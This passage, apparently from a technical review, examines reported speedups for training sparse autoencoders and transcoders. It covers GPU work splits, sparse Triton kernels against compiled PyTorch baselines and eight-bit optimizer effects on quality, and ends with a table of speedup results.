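| Encoder and decoder split by latent | 1.025 | 0.800 | 0.224 | 1.0 |
| New split, refilled dense table | 0.552 | 0.451 | 0.101 | 1.9 |
| New split, gather then add | 0.436 | 0.334 | 0.102 | 2.4 |
| New split, fused embedding bag | 0.355 | 0.281 | 0.074 | 2.9 |

The second row is the most informative because it uses the same number of decoder operations as the first, so its gain comes entirely from dividing the work differently. In the original arrangement, each GPU holds some of the latents and computes a partial reconstruction for every layer, and the GPUs must then sum these large partial results. In the new arrangement, each GPU receives the list of active latents and computes its own slice of every reconstruction, so no sum across GPUs is needed. According to the paper, this also reduces the decoder's memory traffic on each GPU by a factor of 2.2.

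The new split accounts for 0.473 of the 0.670 seconds saved per step, or 71%. Skipping the zeros saves the other 0.197 seconds and makes the step 1.6 times as fast. A researcher who trains on one GPU has no partial reconstructions to exchange, so they would get none of the communication savings.

Operations fell 56-fold, as described earlier, but the step time fell far less because arithmetic seems to have taken only a small part of it even before the change. The paper doesn't name its GPUs, but if they were H100s, all 128 shared one transcoder, and d was 4,096 (the vector length of Qwen3-8B), the dense products would take about 71 milliseconds at peak speed, whereas the measured computation took 451. With the embedding bag, the remaining products would take just over 1 millisecond at peak, compared with 281 measured.

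The paper includes memory access in its computation times and doesn't break them down further. Some of the 281 milliseconds probably goes into selecting the active latents, which the operation count doesn't include. Each GPU proposes 360 candidates per token, so finding the exact cutoff involves up to 46,080 candidates for each of 8,192 tokens.

The result is also a poor guide to ordinary SAEs, because this transcoder's decoder is 18.5 times as large as its encoder, whereas in an SAE the two are the same size. With a single layer, the paper's formulas give a factor of 4 instead of 56.

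The saving is still large for this kind of model. Training on 3.2 billion tokens works out to about 4,900 GPU-hours at 0.355 seconds per batch, compared with 14,200 at 1.025 seconds. The real saving would be somewhat smaller because the first quarter of training uses more active latents.

### What the baseline already does

The smallest reported gain comes from the strictest comparison. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (EMNLP 2025) started from OpenAI's Triton kernels, which already decode sparsely, and fused the loss into the decoder. This made the step about 5% faster at 65,536 latents. The fused kernel avoids writing out the reconstructions and reading them back, but at 64 tokens per batch the reconstructions take less than a megabyte, so most of the gain probably comes from launching fewer kernels and may not persist at larger batch sizes.

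T-Tech's model card uses PyTorch's compiler as the baseline instead, with the same 65,536 latents and d = 2,304:

| k | Compiled PyTorch (milliseconds) | Triton kernel (milliseconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.787 | 5.576 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 11.746 | 6.339 | 1.9 |
| 128 | 18.877 | 7.961 | 2.4 |

The compiled version must also decode sparsely, because its time rises with k and a dense product's time would not. Both versions also peak at about 2.9 gibibytes of memory, which is consistent with this. The comparison is therefore between two sparse decoders, and its speedups shouldn't be compared directly with Flash-SAE's 13.6-fold speedup.

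The table also illustrates Amdahl's law. If step time is linear in k, the first and last rows imply that about 5 milliseconds of each version's step don't depend on k. The part that grows with k is about four times as fast in Triton, but because of the fixed part, the whole step is only 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast. The card doesn't state the GPU or the batch size. At k = 128, its Triton step uses less than half the memory reported in the paper, so the two benchmarks must have used different settings.

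T-Tech's largest gains are for HierarchicalTopK, which trains one SAE to reconstruct well at several values of k. At k = 128, the Triton version took 10.609 milliseconds and the compiled version took 43.851. Peak memory was 2.93 gibibytes with Triton and 19.80 with the compiled version. The compiled version stores a running reconstruction for each successive latent and the Triton version doesn't, so this gain depends on the training method and doesn't extend to ordinary TopK.

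Compiled PyTorch is a much harder baseline to beat than uncompiled PyTorch. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, compiling cut an embedding lookup from 0.182 to 0.044 milliseconds without a handwritten kernel. An SAE's sparse decoder does nearly the same operation, so turning on the compiler may provide part of a custom kernel's speedup over uncompiled PyTorch. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues compare every new kernel with the fastest of three baselines.

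Number formats can also make a baseline ambiguous. With 262,144 latents, d = 2,304 and 4,096 tokens, chanind-goodfire measured 178.7 milliseconds per step in "full precision" on an H100. BF16 weights and eight-bit averages for Adam reduced this to 126.9 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.41. But six dense products in ordinary four-byte arithmetic would take at least 443 milliseconds on that GPU, so the full-precision program must have used a faster mode or computed fewer dense products. The most likely explanation is TF32, in which the GPU rounds four-byte numbers before multiplying them. A baseline that did all its arithmetic in four-byte precision would have been slower, and the speedup larger.

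### When the faster program trains a different SAE

Exact kernels should leave the SAE almost unchanged, so comparing their times is enough. Faster methods that change training also need a comparison of SAE quality, and the usual tests can miss a drop in quality.

In chanind-goodfire's experiments at 32,768 latents, storing Adam's averages in eight bits made no detectable difference on 113 classification tasks. But on tokens at the start of a sequence, the reconstruction error on Gemma-2-2B was 23 times that of the full-precision SAE. These tokens have unusually large activations, and the SAEs were not trained on them. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small changes are preserved on average, reduced the error to about twice the full-precision level. It added only 1.6% to the step time at a million latents.

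The effect on JumpReLU was easier to miss because it didn't show up in the training loss. With the same settings, the full-precision SAE ended with 17 active latents per token and the eight-bit one with 70, because the optimizer's rounding had nearly stopped the thresholds from rising. Keeping full-precision averages for the thresholds alone largely prevented this, though only one short run tested it. A speed test comparing the two SAEs would also have been misleading, since gathering 70 directions takes about four times as long as gathering 17.

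Saving memory can also slow training. To fit wider dictionaries, chanind-goodfire recomputed the widest tables in blocks instead of storing them. This halved peak memory but made each step 1.39 times as long at 524,288 latents and 1.31 times as long at 786,432. A million-latent SAE then trained on one H100 at about 0.8 seconds per step. That run lasted only 200 steps, so it shows that the program fits in memory and runs, but not how good the resulting SAE is.

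### Reported speedups side by side

The table includes speedups for SAEs and closely related models. The figures for Gao and colleagues and for KronSAE are operation counts, and the others are measured times. Every measurement comes from the people who developed the method or ran the experiment, and none has a reported independent replication.

| Source | Timed or counted part | Baseline | Latents | Hardware | Result | Independent check |
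|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Operations in a training step | Six dense products | Limit of extreme sparsity | None | Up to 6× fewer | Formula agrees with the count above |
| Kurochkin and colleagues (KronSAE) | Operations in the encoder | Dense encoder | 16,384 to 65,536 | None | Over 40% fewer | Formula agrees with the count above |
| *Prof-K* | Training step | Same program with torch.topk | 262,144 | DGX H100 | 1.30× | None reported |
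| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Training step of a transcoder | Dense decoder, split by latent | 36 layers of 32,768 | 128 GPUs, model not stated | 2.9× | None reported |
| *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* | Training step | OpenAI's sparse Triton kernel | 65,536 | Not stated | About 1.05× | None reported |
| T-Tech, TopK | Training step | Compiled PyTorch | 65,536 | Not stated | 1.6× to 2.4× | None reported |
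| T-Tech, HierarchicalTopK | Training step | Compiled PyTorch | 65,536 | Not stated | 1.9× to 4.1× | None reported |
| *Flash-SAE* | Decoder only | PyTorch, dense | 65,536 | RTX 4070 | 13.6× | None reported |
| *Flash-SAE* | Forward pass | PyTorch, dense | 65,536 | RTX 4070 | 1.78× | None reported |
| chanind-goodfire | Training step | Same program in "full precision" | 262,144 | H100 | 1.41× | None reported |
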